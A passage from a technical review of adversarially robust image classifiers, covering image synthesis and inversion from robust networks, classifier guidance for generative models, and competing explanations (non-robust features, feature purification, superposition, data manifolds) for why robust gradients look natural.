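With a standard network, the representations matched closely, but the first photograph hardly changed. Two pictures that look completely different to people therefore had nearly identical representations in the layer the network uses to classify them. With a robust network, the first photograph came to resemble the second, with the same main features but different details. The result was similar when the descent started from other photographs or from random noise.

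Engstrom and colleagues then limited how much they could change the image. On the standard network, a small change was enough to bring the representation close to the target. On the robust network, the representation remained far from the target until the limit was much larger than the $L_2$ distance of 3 used in training, so adversarial training affected the network's behaviour well beyond that distance. When the limit was too small for the representations to match, some features of the target still appeared in the image.

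Most of the experiments used networks trained on Restricted ImageNet, whose nine classes are all groups of animals. Starting from noise, Engstrom and colleagues could still recover recognisable versions of images unlike the training data, including photographs from other ImageNet classes and even structured random patterns. The representation evidently keeps a lot of information that doesn't help distinguish between the animal classes.

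Engstrom and colleagues also used this to blend two photographs. They averaged the photographs' representations in varying proportions and found an image to match each mixture. The results were plausible intermediate pictures, whereas averaging the pixels makes one photograph show faintly through the other. With standard networks, the results stayed close to the pixel average, where gradient descent had started.

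### Seeing and editing single features

One can also maximise a single activation instead of matching the whole representation, using $J(x) = -R(x)_i$. The resulting image shows what the $i$-th activation responds to. This technique, feature visualisation, usually gives unintelligible images on standard networks, so researchers had added image priors, which are rules or models that favour natural-looking pictures. Examples include random shifts during the descent, gradient smoothing, and a separate generator that can only produce realistic images.

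Engstrom and colleagues objected that such additions make it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the prior. They used none on robust networks. A given activation produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, including noise. The test photographs that activated it most strongly also contained that pattern, which ties the pattern to what the activation does on real images. Patterns from a standard VGG16, a network known for relatively clear visualisations, were harder to recognise even with random shifts and rotations.

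The descent used for visualisation can also edit images if it is stopped early. Engstrom and colleagues started from a photograph and stopped as soon as the chosen activation was larger than all the others in the representation. Increasing one activation added stripes to whatever the photograph showed, and increasing another added red limbs. Santurkar and colleagues combined this method with a mask so that a user could paint features such as grass or sky onto selected parts of a picture.

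### Training a decoder instead

Inversion by descent is slow. Engstrom and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps per image. It also leaves open how much information a representation holds, since the search may fail even when the information is there. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) replaced the search with a decoder, a second network trained to turn activations back into images in one pass. The classifier and the decoder together form an autoencoder.

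The classifier's weights stay fixed while the decoder trains. The decoder's loss can have three parts: the difference between the original and reconstructed pixels, the difference between the activations the two images produce in the classifier, and a penalty when another network can distinguish the reconstruction from a real photograph. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues gave the decoder the same layers as the classifier in reverse order. They used the same design for standard and robust classifiers, so any difference in quality comes from the activations.

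| Classifier and data | PSNR from standard activations | PSNR from robust activations |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 15.1 dB | 17.2 dB |
| VGG-16, 143 ImageNet classes | 18.4 dB | 21.1 dB |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 17.4 dB | 22.1 dB |

A gain of 3 decibels halves the squared error, so the largest gain in the table, for WideResNet, reduces it to about a third. The robust VGG-16 gave better reconstructions than the standard one despite its lower clean accuracy (48.7% against 65.0%). For AlexNet with all three losses, however, reconstructions from robust activations were slightly worse on LPIPS, the measure of visual similarity that Srinivas and colleagues used for gradients.

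More robustness did not always help. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained AlexNet with four perturbation limits. PSNR rose with each increase in the limit, but LPIPS and SSIM, a measure of local structure, were best at the second-smallest limit. This resembles the rise and fall that Srinivas and colleagues found in the similarity between gradients and the score.

The robust autoencoder also reconstructed images of unfamiliar sizes more accurately. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues enlarged photographs tenfold without retraining the decoder, PSNR was 24.0 decibels with robust activations and 13.1 with standard ones. With extra connections to preserve detail, the robust version removed noise from photographs about as well as two older specialised methods and better than the standard version. However, activations that are easy to invert may help an attacker reconstruct private images.

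On the robust AlexNet, Engstrom and colleagues' descent method achieved an SSIM of 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match, and the decoder achieved 0.36. A decoder trained on the standard AlexNet achieved 0.31, so the standard network's activations hold much of the information needed to rebuild an image, even if plain descent on the pixels cannot recover it. This result complicates the contrast that Engstrom and colleagues drew between robust and standard networks.

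### Guiding diffusion and flow models

Diffusion models later overtook both generative adversarial networks and robust classifiers as image generators. A diffusion model removes noise from an image step by step, and a classifier trained on noisy images can steer it towards a chosen class $y$. This method, called classifier guidance, adds the gradient $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y \mid x_t, t)$ to the update at each step, where $x_t$ is the partly denoised image and $t$ indicates how much noise remains.

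In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) replaced the usual classifier with a robust one. Existing robust networks were unsuitable because they had not been trained on images at the noise levels used in diffusion. They therefore added noise to each training image and then attacked it within an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, stopping as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer. Without this stopping rule, heavy noise and a full attack together can overwhelm the classifier early in training.

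In theory, a robust classifier should give better guidance because adversarial training depends on the input gradient, which the attack follows. Ordinary training does not directly constrain that gradient, as Srinivas and Fleuret had shown. Adding the same function to every logit does not affect guidance, because guidance uses the gradient of a log-probability, which the addition leaves unchanged.

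Kawar and colleagues generated 50,000 ImageNet images at 128 by 128 pixels with each method. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

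Most of the improvement in FID comes from using a classifier, whether or not it is robust. Making the classifier robust improves FID slightly more but somewhat reduces variety. The ordinary classifier may have done nearly as well because it was also trained on noisy images, which Kaur and colleagues had found makes gradients more readable.

Guidance with an ordinary classifier might also lower FID partly by acting as an adversarial attack on Inception, the network used to compute FID. Kawar and colleagues therefore asked people to compare 200 pairs of images, with both images in a pair generated from the same class and random start. The robust classifier had a modest advantage, with 40.4% of the 5,018 answers favouring it, 32.4% favouring the ordinary one, and the rest expressing no preference.

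Robust classifiers have since found a similar use in flow matching models, which turn noise into an image by following a learned velocity at each point in time. Small errors in the velocity build up as the image forms. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) run the flow backwards from real images and record the points it passes through. Running the flow forwards from any of these points should lead to a real image. They train a classifier to distinguish the recorded points from those reached during ordinary generation, then use its gradient to nudge new samples towards the recorded points. Adversarial training keeps that gradient stable and meaningful. The classifier does not recognise objects, so its usefulness depends on this well-behaved gradient. Bojan and colleagues report better images on CIFAR-10 and 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet with little extra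 computation. They also describe a second corrector that estimates the score directly, so a robust classifier is not the only way to correct the flow.

### One network that classifies, resists and generates

A more ambitious approach is to train one network for all three purposes. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interpret the network's logits as an energy, a number that should be low for realistic images. They train the network so that clean, attacked and generated images all have similar energies.

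On CIFAR-10, their best network had a clean accuracy of 90.4%, a robust accuracy of about 66% under $L_\infty$ attack and an FID of 27.4. In a test with a related version, adversarial training alone gave an FID of 173.5. Most of the improvement came from adding the term that matches the energies of clean and attacked images, which reduced the FID to 42.6. Adding the term for generated images reduced it further to 39.7.

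These FIDs depend heavily on how the descent starts. Jiang and colleagues list two scores for an earlier robust network, 30.7 with one way of choosing starting images and 177.9 with another. FIDs for classifiers are therefore hard to compare across papers.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, brought this approach to ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Their method, dual adversarial training, begins with an ordinary robust classifier and continues training it with two losses. One is the usual adversarial loss for classification. The other uses the network's total score for an image, taken over all the classes:

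$$s(x) = \log \sum_y \exp f_y(x)$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the logit for class $y$. The training program takes photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes and changes their pixels for $T$ steps to raise $s$. The second loss trains the network to give real ImageNet images a high total score and these altered photographs a low one. As the network improves, unrealistic changes stop raising the score, so the pixel updates must become more realistic. This resembles a generative adversarial network, with gradient updates to the pixels in place of the generator.

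Yin and colleagues compared the results with those of dedicated generators. The table lists some of these comparisons, with the number of steps needed to make one image.

| Model | Type | FID | Inception Score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | classifier | 15.12 | 286.2 | 13 |
| The same after dual training, $T=30$ | joint | 5.28 | 319.3 | 14 |
| ConvNeXt-L after dual training | joint | 3.29 | 310.2 | 36 |
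| BigGAN-deep (2018) | adversarial generator | 6.95 | 203.6 | 1 |
| LDM-4-G (2022) | diffusion | 3.60 | 247.7 | 250 |
| DiT-XL/2-G (2023) | diffusion | 2.27 | 278.2 | 250 |
| VAR-d30-re (2024) | autoregressive | 1.73 | 350.2 | 10 |

The best joint model has a better FID than a leading 2022 diffusion model, with about half as many parameters, and generates images about five times as fast. It remains behind the best generators of 2023 and 2024, and the comparison includes no newer models. It also has an advantage over the other models because its descent starts from a real photograph of something else instead of from noise. Yin and colleagues could train the method from noise alone, but photographs gave the best images.

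Training a network to generate images still lowers its accuracy. For the ResNet-50, clean accuracy fell from 64.9% to 56.0% and robust accuracy from 40.0% to 37.1%. With $T=15$, robust accuracy did not fall and clean accuracy fell only to 61.3%, but the FID was 6.87. The ConvNeXt-L, a larger and more modern network, lost less clean accuracy, falling from 78.3% to 75.8%.

The same comparison shows that robustness alone does not make a good generator. Before dual training, a much larger ResNet was more accurate and more robust than the ResNet-50, but its FID was worse (37.33 versus 15.12). The ConvNeXt-L had an FID of 44.46 at that stage. Yin and colleagues list zero steps for it, so this is apparently the score of the starting photographs, and following the network's gradients seems to have brought no improvement. Part of the reason may be that the ConvNeXt-L had trained against $L_\infty$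 attacks, while the two ResNets had trained against $L_2$ attacks.

### Counterfactual images

Gradient descent on an image's pixels can also help explain a classifier's decision. A counterfactual image shows what would have to change in a photograph for the network to give a different answer. To produce one, a user picks the other answer and raises its score while keeping the image close to the original. On a standard network, this gives an ordinary adversarial example, which tells a person very little. Researchers therefore first used robust networks, and later used diffusion models guided partly by a robust network to explain other classifiers.

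Yin and colleagues tested whether their joint training improves counterfactuals. They changed training images towards other classes within various $L_2$ limits and measured the FID between the results and real images of each target class. They compared their network with RATIO, a robust network from 2020 that also learns to be unsure about images from outside its classes. RATIO needed a limit of 8 to reach 89% average confidence in the target class, with an FID of 43.2. The joint network reached similar confidence with a limit of only 4, and its images were more realistic, with an FID of 25.5.

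The picture comes from the network that made the decision, so no outside generator can add details that this network ignores. But FID measures only how realistic the pictures are, not whether they help anyone predict what the network will do. Yin and colleagues also found their network well calibrated on CIFAR-10 but overconfident on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so a confidence of 89% on those two datasets would overstate how often it is right.

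### Whether robustness is necessary

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained detailed images from networks with no adversarial training, although the failures on standard networks had suggested that this kind of generation required robustness. They used CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a text into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and matching pictures and texts get similar embeddings. CLIP models are easy to fool with small changes. Plain gradient descent on the pixels towards a caption's embedding gives the usual noise-like pattern, which CLIP scores as an almost perfect match for the caption.

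Fort and Whitaker changed the description of the image and left the model alone. They wrote the image as a sum of layers $P_r$ at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and adjusted all the layers at once:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The function tanh keeps every value between 0 and 1. One value in a coarse layer affects many pixels of the final image, so its gradient is roughly the sum of theirs. If neighbouring pixels all need to become brighter, their gradients add up and the coarse value changes quickly. If the gradients vary like noise from pixel to pixel, they mostly cancel.

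The finest layer could still hold a noise-like pattern. To prevent this, each of the 100 steps averaged the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each shifted by up to 56 pixels and given random noise. Fort and Whitaker found that neither the layers nor these random changes were enough alone. In their comparison, the random changes with an ensemble of three CLIP models gave some structure, and adding the layers gave a coherent picture.

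They used this method to generate volcanoes, city scenes and recognisable national flags from captions. They also recovered images from their embeddings. The reconstructions kept the main objects, layout and style of the original but changed the details, much like those Engstrom and colleagues had obtained from robust networks.

This makes it hard to argue that only robust networks contain enough information to build an image. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also used a decoder to rebuild images from a standard network's activations. Many images match any given representation, some natural and others noise-like. On a standard network, plain gradient descent usually reaches a noise-like image because it is closer to the starting point. Adversarial training removes many of these nearby solutions, while Fort and Whitaker change the search to avoid them.

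Engstrom and colleagues' objection to image priors applies only partly here. The prior, a preference for changes shared across scales, contains no information about volcanoes or the Swiss flag, so that knowledge must come from CLIP. But the prior does affect how natural the pictures look, so the pictures cannot show which changes CLIP is most sensitive to. Plain descent on CLIP finds noise, which suggests that CLIP is most sensitive to unnatural changes. With a robust network, plain descent reveals both what the network has learned and what it is sensitive to.

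Fort and Whitaker's method averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, as Kaur and colleagues did to attack a classifier made robust by randomized smoothing. The method therefore follows the gradient of a smoothed version of CLIP, which may be more robust to small changes than CLIP itself.

The evidence for Direct Ascent Synthesis is mainly selected pictures, with no FID or Inception Score to compare with other generators. Quality varied between runs and captions, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. CLIP learned from captions that describe whole scenes, so it may encode more visual detail than a network trained on a thousand class labels. Running the method on a standard and a robust version of the same ImageNet classifier would show how much adversarial training still adds when the search itself favours natural images.

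## Robust and non-robust features as an explanation

Plain gradient descent on an image produces noise with a standard network but recognisable features with a robust one. Tsipras and colleagues offered the first explanation of this difference. On their account, a standard network combines many weak patterns that predict the label but that people ignore. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the network has to rely on stronger ones.

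### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a task simple enough to work out by hand. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input consists of one strong feature $x_1$ and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature matches it only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01, because their independent noise mostly cancels. The average has the wrong sign only if the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that follows its sign is right about 99.9%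 of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature by that much against the label. This moves the mean of the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature still scores 95%.

Both classifiers are linear, so the input gradient of each one's score is simply its list of weights:

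| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gradient at the strong feature | Gradient at each weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 1 | 0 |

The first gradient is spread thinly over 10,000 weak features, and the second is concentrated in the single strong one. The most accurate classifier for this task also uses the strong feature, but about 80% of the squared length of its gradient still lies in the weak ones. In a photograph, each feature would be a pattern covering many pixels, and thousands of faint, overlapping patterns would look like static.

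Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape the conflict in this task. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an $L_\infty$ attacker with a limit of at least $2\eta$. For $p = 0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%.

The attacker can make an input of one class look exactly like an ordinary input of the other. If an input of class $+1$ has a correct strong feature, reversing its weak features makes it look like an input of class $-1$ whose strong feature is wrong. Such misleading inputs make up 5% of ordinary data. A classifier with 1% error can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it labels at least four fifths of them $-1$. It must therefore also label the attacked inputs that look like them $-1$, which is incorrect.

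More training data would not remove the conflict, because it lies in the distribution itself. But the theorem assumes a strong feature that is sometimes wrong and an attacker who can reverse all the weak features, and it does not establish that photographs have this structure. Tsipras and colleagues note that people seem to be both accurate and robust, although they are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks.

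A second theorem covers the classifiers that training finds when the weak features are slightly stronger, with a mean of at least 0.04 for $d = 10{,}000$, and $p$ is at most 0.975. With ordinary training, a support vector machine (a common type of linear classifier) then reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, both accuracies equal $p$.

Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding the other pixels raised accuracy but reduced robustness.

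### Separating the features of real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same division in photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if the first of these quantities is positive, and robust if the second is positive too:

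$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

In the example above, the strong feature scores 0.90 and 0.84. Each weak feature scores 0.03 and $-0.03$, which makes it useful but non-robust.

Nobody can list the features of a deep network, so Ilyas and colleagues used networks to edit the training data. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked another training image at random and edited it to match the first image's representation in a robust ResNet-50, then gave it the first image's label. Engstrom and colleagues had used the same technique, called representation inversion. Because the starting image was unrelated to the label, only features that the robust network uses should still predict the label. They called the result a robust dataset and built a non-robust dataset in the same way from a standard network. The images in the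 non-robust dataset still looked like the starting images, so their labels seemed wrong to people.

They then trained new networks on both datasets in the ordinary way and tested them on real images:

| Training data and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original data, adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
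| Robust dataset, standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust dataset, standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network can therefore gain some robustness from its training images without adversarial training. At the larger perturbation limit, though, its robust accuracy is less than a third of that of the network used to produce the images.

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and used PGD to alter the image so that a standard network assigned it to that class. They changed CIFAR-10 images by an $L_2$ distance of at most 0.5. They then relabelled each image as its target class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" when only an invisible change made it cat-like. With random target classes, a new network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary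 CIFAR-10 test images. In the same experiment on Restricted ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9%.

In a stricter version of the experiment, each image was labeled with the class after its true one. The visible features then pointed to the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would get almost every test image wrong. Test accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. This is strong evidence that adversarial changes contain real information about the classes, and that networks learn it in ordinary training even when visible features predict the training labels equally well.

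If different networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack on one should also fool the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

The evidence does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". Some visible information may also leak into the randomly relabelled images, but by one measurement this leakage accounts for only a little of the accuracy.

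Ilyas and colleagues also used a mathematical model to explain readable gradients. In the model, two classes have Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier uses the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so its gradient is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Suppose $\mu = (1, 0.1)$ and the two features are independent, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The gradient is then $(1, 10)$, which points mainly along the second feature, although the class means differ ten times as much in the first.

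They proved that adversarial training with an $L_2$ limit still learns the correct mean but mixes the learned covariance with the identity matrix, as if every feature were noisier than it is. The exact formula is more complicated, but adding 1 to both variances shows the effect. The gradient becomes about $(0.5, 0.1)$, close to the direction from one class average to the other. Moving an image along such a gradient makes it look more like the other class. With more than two features, the theorem guarantees better alignment only in the worst case over possible class means, so it does not cover every dataset.

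This explanation supports the view of Ross and Doshi-Velez that the noise in a standard gradient is accurate.

### How useful the hidden patterns are

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account of Ilyas and colleagues to medical images, where a robust network's gradients are also more anatomically meaningful than a standard network's. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may be unable to see non-robust features because their eyesight is not acute enough or because they cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image.

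Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubted that these patterns count as features, because Ilyas and colleagues had tested them only on supervised classification. A meaningless mark stamped on every picture of a cat would also pass that test. Li and colleagues therefore built robust and non-robust datasets by the same inversion method and trained encoders on them using supervised learning and three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same image similar representations; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion. They then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output and divided its accuracy by that of the same method trained on the original images.

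On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the worst ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. The results show that the non-robust patterns contain much less reusable information than the visible ones, but they do not overturn the relabelling experiment, because a shortcut that works on new test images is still predictive.

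Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to test networks trained on robust datasets. With an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, robust accuracy was 18.9%, not far below the figure Ilyas and colleagues reported. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255, supervised training on such data gave at most about 12%, and contrastive learning gave 0.23%. Removing non-robust features from the data is evidently not enough to make a network robust, and the training method also matters.

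They do not discuss gradients, but their view implies that the noise in a standard network's gradient should depend on the training method. Their attacks, which follow gradients, support this. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures with supervised training, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Readable gradients should vary less between methods, because robust features worked for all four.

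Non-robust features do not always help, even in supervised classification. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on those images.

### Where the patterns sit in the network

Ilyas and colleagues describe features of the data, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied the weights and reached a different view of what adversarial training removes. In their model, an image is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary $M_1,\dots,M_d$, plus noise. A typical image contains about $k$ patterns, with $k$ much smaller than $\sqrt d$. The label depends on which patterns are present and on their signs.

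They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer network gives many neurons weights of roughly this form:

$$w \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j} \pm M_{j'}$$

The neuron has learned one clean pattern, $M_j$, plus a small amount of all the others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent adds whatever correlates with the label on average, and the sum of all the patterns, with suitable signs, always correlates slightly with the label.

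The mixture hardly affects ordinary images, because each contains only a few of the patterns. But an attacker can add a little of every pattern at once, and the mixture responds to them all. For inputs of equal length, its response to such an attack is about $\sqrt d$ times its largest usual response to an image, or 100 times for $d = 10{,}000$. Removing the mixture therefore barely reduces the loss in ordinary training but reduces it substantially in adversarial training.

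Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training can make a network robust with only a small change to its weights. In their setting, ordinary training gives almost perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training then makes the network almost perfectly robust to any change within a certain $L_2$ distance. It does this by cleaning up the features the network already has, without adding or discarding any. A linear classifier cannot become this robust on the same task because, unlike neurons with a threshold, it cannot ignore small signals.

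This explanation predicts that, before adversarial training, the gradient should point to a most harmful change that is a dense sum of many patterns and looks like noise. Afterwards, that change should contain only a few patterns and resemble real images. Allen-Zhu and Li saw this shift in pictures from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised the network's robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%, while most neurons' weights stayed close to their earlier direction.

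Purification also fits a result that is hard to explain with the simplest version of the weak-feature account. Aggarwal and colleagues' network, trained with a limit of 1/255, had readable gradients and lost no clean accuracy. If the noise in its gradient had come mainly from features the network needed, removing that noise should have lowered accuracy. However, the relabelling experiment shows that adversarial changes predict the label well, which the dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and Li do not explain as directly. Both processes may occur in real networks, but the proofs cover only two-layer networks on artificial data, so they cannot settle how much each contributes.

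A more recent account attributes the noise to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which causes little trouble if few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) connected superposition with adversarial examples, but left open how far the idea applied to real networks. In the 2022 paper's small models, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

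Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their small network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. If it represents all 100 with directions of equal length, the typical overlap between two directions must be at least about 0.2. An attacker who changes each of the other 99 features by 0.02, in whichever direction pushes the target feature the desired way, can shift the target by $99 \times 0.02 \times 0.2 \approx 0.4$. This change has an $L_2$ length of about 0.2, so it shifts the target twice as far as a direct change of the same length would.

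If this is right, the gradient for "dog" in a network whose features overlap heavily should include many features unrelated to dogs, and their sum should look like noise. With less overlap, the gradient should consist mainly of features related to dogs.

When Gorton and Lewis made the features rarer, their small networks packed in more of them and became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced this packing, which is called superposition. They then used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations as combinations of a few features, to examine ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage measured. They could not change superposition directly in these networks, so they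 could not show that it causes the vulnerability there.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links this account to that of Ilyas and colleagues. In a similar small network with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The setup made this outcome nearly inevitable, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the attack could move the input by a distance of roughly 1, enough to overwhelm any of them.

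*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against a simple link between superposition and robustness. It also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread among them. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was hard or the network small. When the task was easy and the network had spare capacity, adversarial training could increase the number while improving robustness. Robustness therefore does not require less superposition, and less superposition cannot fully explain readable gradients.

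### Whether a norm ball describes human vision

These accounts explain why adversarial training removes faint patterns, but not why the remaining patterns should be the ones people use. Tsipras and colleagues attributed the match to the norm ball, the set of small changes the network is trained to ignore, because it contains changes that people ignore too. Engstrom and colleagues called this a prior, a preference built into training before the network sees any data. They compared it to convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Ilyas and colleagues concluded more broadly that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because relying on some predictive features counts as an error only under a human idea of similarity.

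The argument is sound within its limits, but the norm ball contains only a small part of the changes people ignore. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, adding 20 to every value in a photograph brightens it slightly, and nobody would change its label, yet the change is well outside the usual $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Small rotations and shifts can also move an image far outside the ball. Researchers have tried other measures of distance, including ones based on what people can perceive, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that $L_p$ norms remain the most common.

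The ball can also contain changes that people do not ignore. A norm treats all pixels alike, so altering an eye counts the same as altering the grass behind it by the same amount. If the limit is large enough, some images within the ball belong to another class, and adversarial training teaches the network to give them the original label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) demonstrates attacks on robustly trained networks that change the class a person sees without changing the network's answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that when the ball crosses a true class boundary, reducing one kind of error can increase the other. This may partly explain why Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients became less natural under very strong adversarial training.

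Training a network to ignore changes that people ignore also does not force it to use the features that people use. A blue sky behind a horse is a large, plain pattern that a change of 8/255 cannot remove, so it can be a robust feature even though it is not part of the horse. The robust classifier of Santurkar and colleagues, which apparently associated horses with blue sky, had probably learned this feature. Adversarial training favours patterns that are large or high in contrast. Many of these are the edges and parts that people recognise, which would make gradients readable, but the norm ball does not distinguish an object from a background that reliably appears with it.

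## The data-manifold explanation and its test in reverse

A norm ball treats all directions in pixel space alike, but natural images fill very little of that space. Picking the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at random almost always produces static. Researchers therefore often assume that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Turning a dog's head or dimming the light moves a photograph along this surface, while adding static moves it off.

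Srinivas and colleagues used this assumption to explain readable gradients. In their account, a standard network is highly sensitive to changes that lead off the manifold. Robust training removes most of this sensitivity, so the remaining gradient points mainly towards other natural images.

### Sensitivity on and off the manifold

Close to a particular image $x$, a smooth surface is nearly flat, like the ground around a person standing on the Earth. The flat approximation is the tangent space, and a matrix $P_x$ projects any change onto it. A small random change $u$ therefore has an on-manifold part, $P_x u$, and an off-manifold part, $u_{\text{off}} = u - P_x u$. Srinivas and colleagues call a network off-manifold robust if the off-manifold part causes only a small share of its response to noise:

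$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho$$

Here $f$ is the network's output for one class, and $u$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. A similar ratio gives the share of the gradient that leads off the manifold:

$$\frac{\|\nabla_x f(x) - P_x\nabla_x f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2}$$

They proved that the two ratios are equal when the noise is very small. The proof uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces $f(x+u)-f(x)$ with the dot product of $\nabla_x f(x)$ and $u$. The average square of that product is $\sigma^2\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2$. If the noise is entirely off-manifold, only the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes. Dividing one average by the other cancels $\sigma^2$.

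Suppose images have only two pixel values and all natural images lie on a horizontal line. At one of these images, a network's gradient is $(3, 4)$, with a component of 3 along the line and 4 perpendicular to it. Adding noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ to each pixel produces a mean squared change in the output of 0.0025, and adding only the vertical part of the noise produces 0.0016. The ratio is 0.64, which equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length, $16/25$. If training reduces the gradient to $(3, 0.5)$, both ratios fall to about 0.03.

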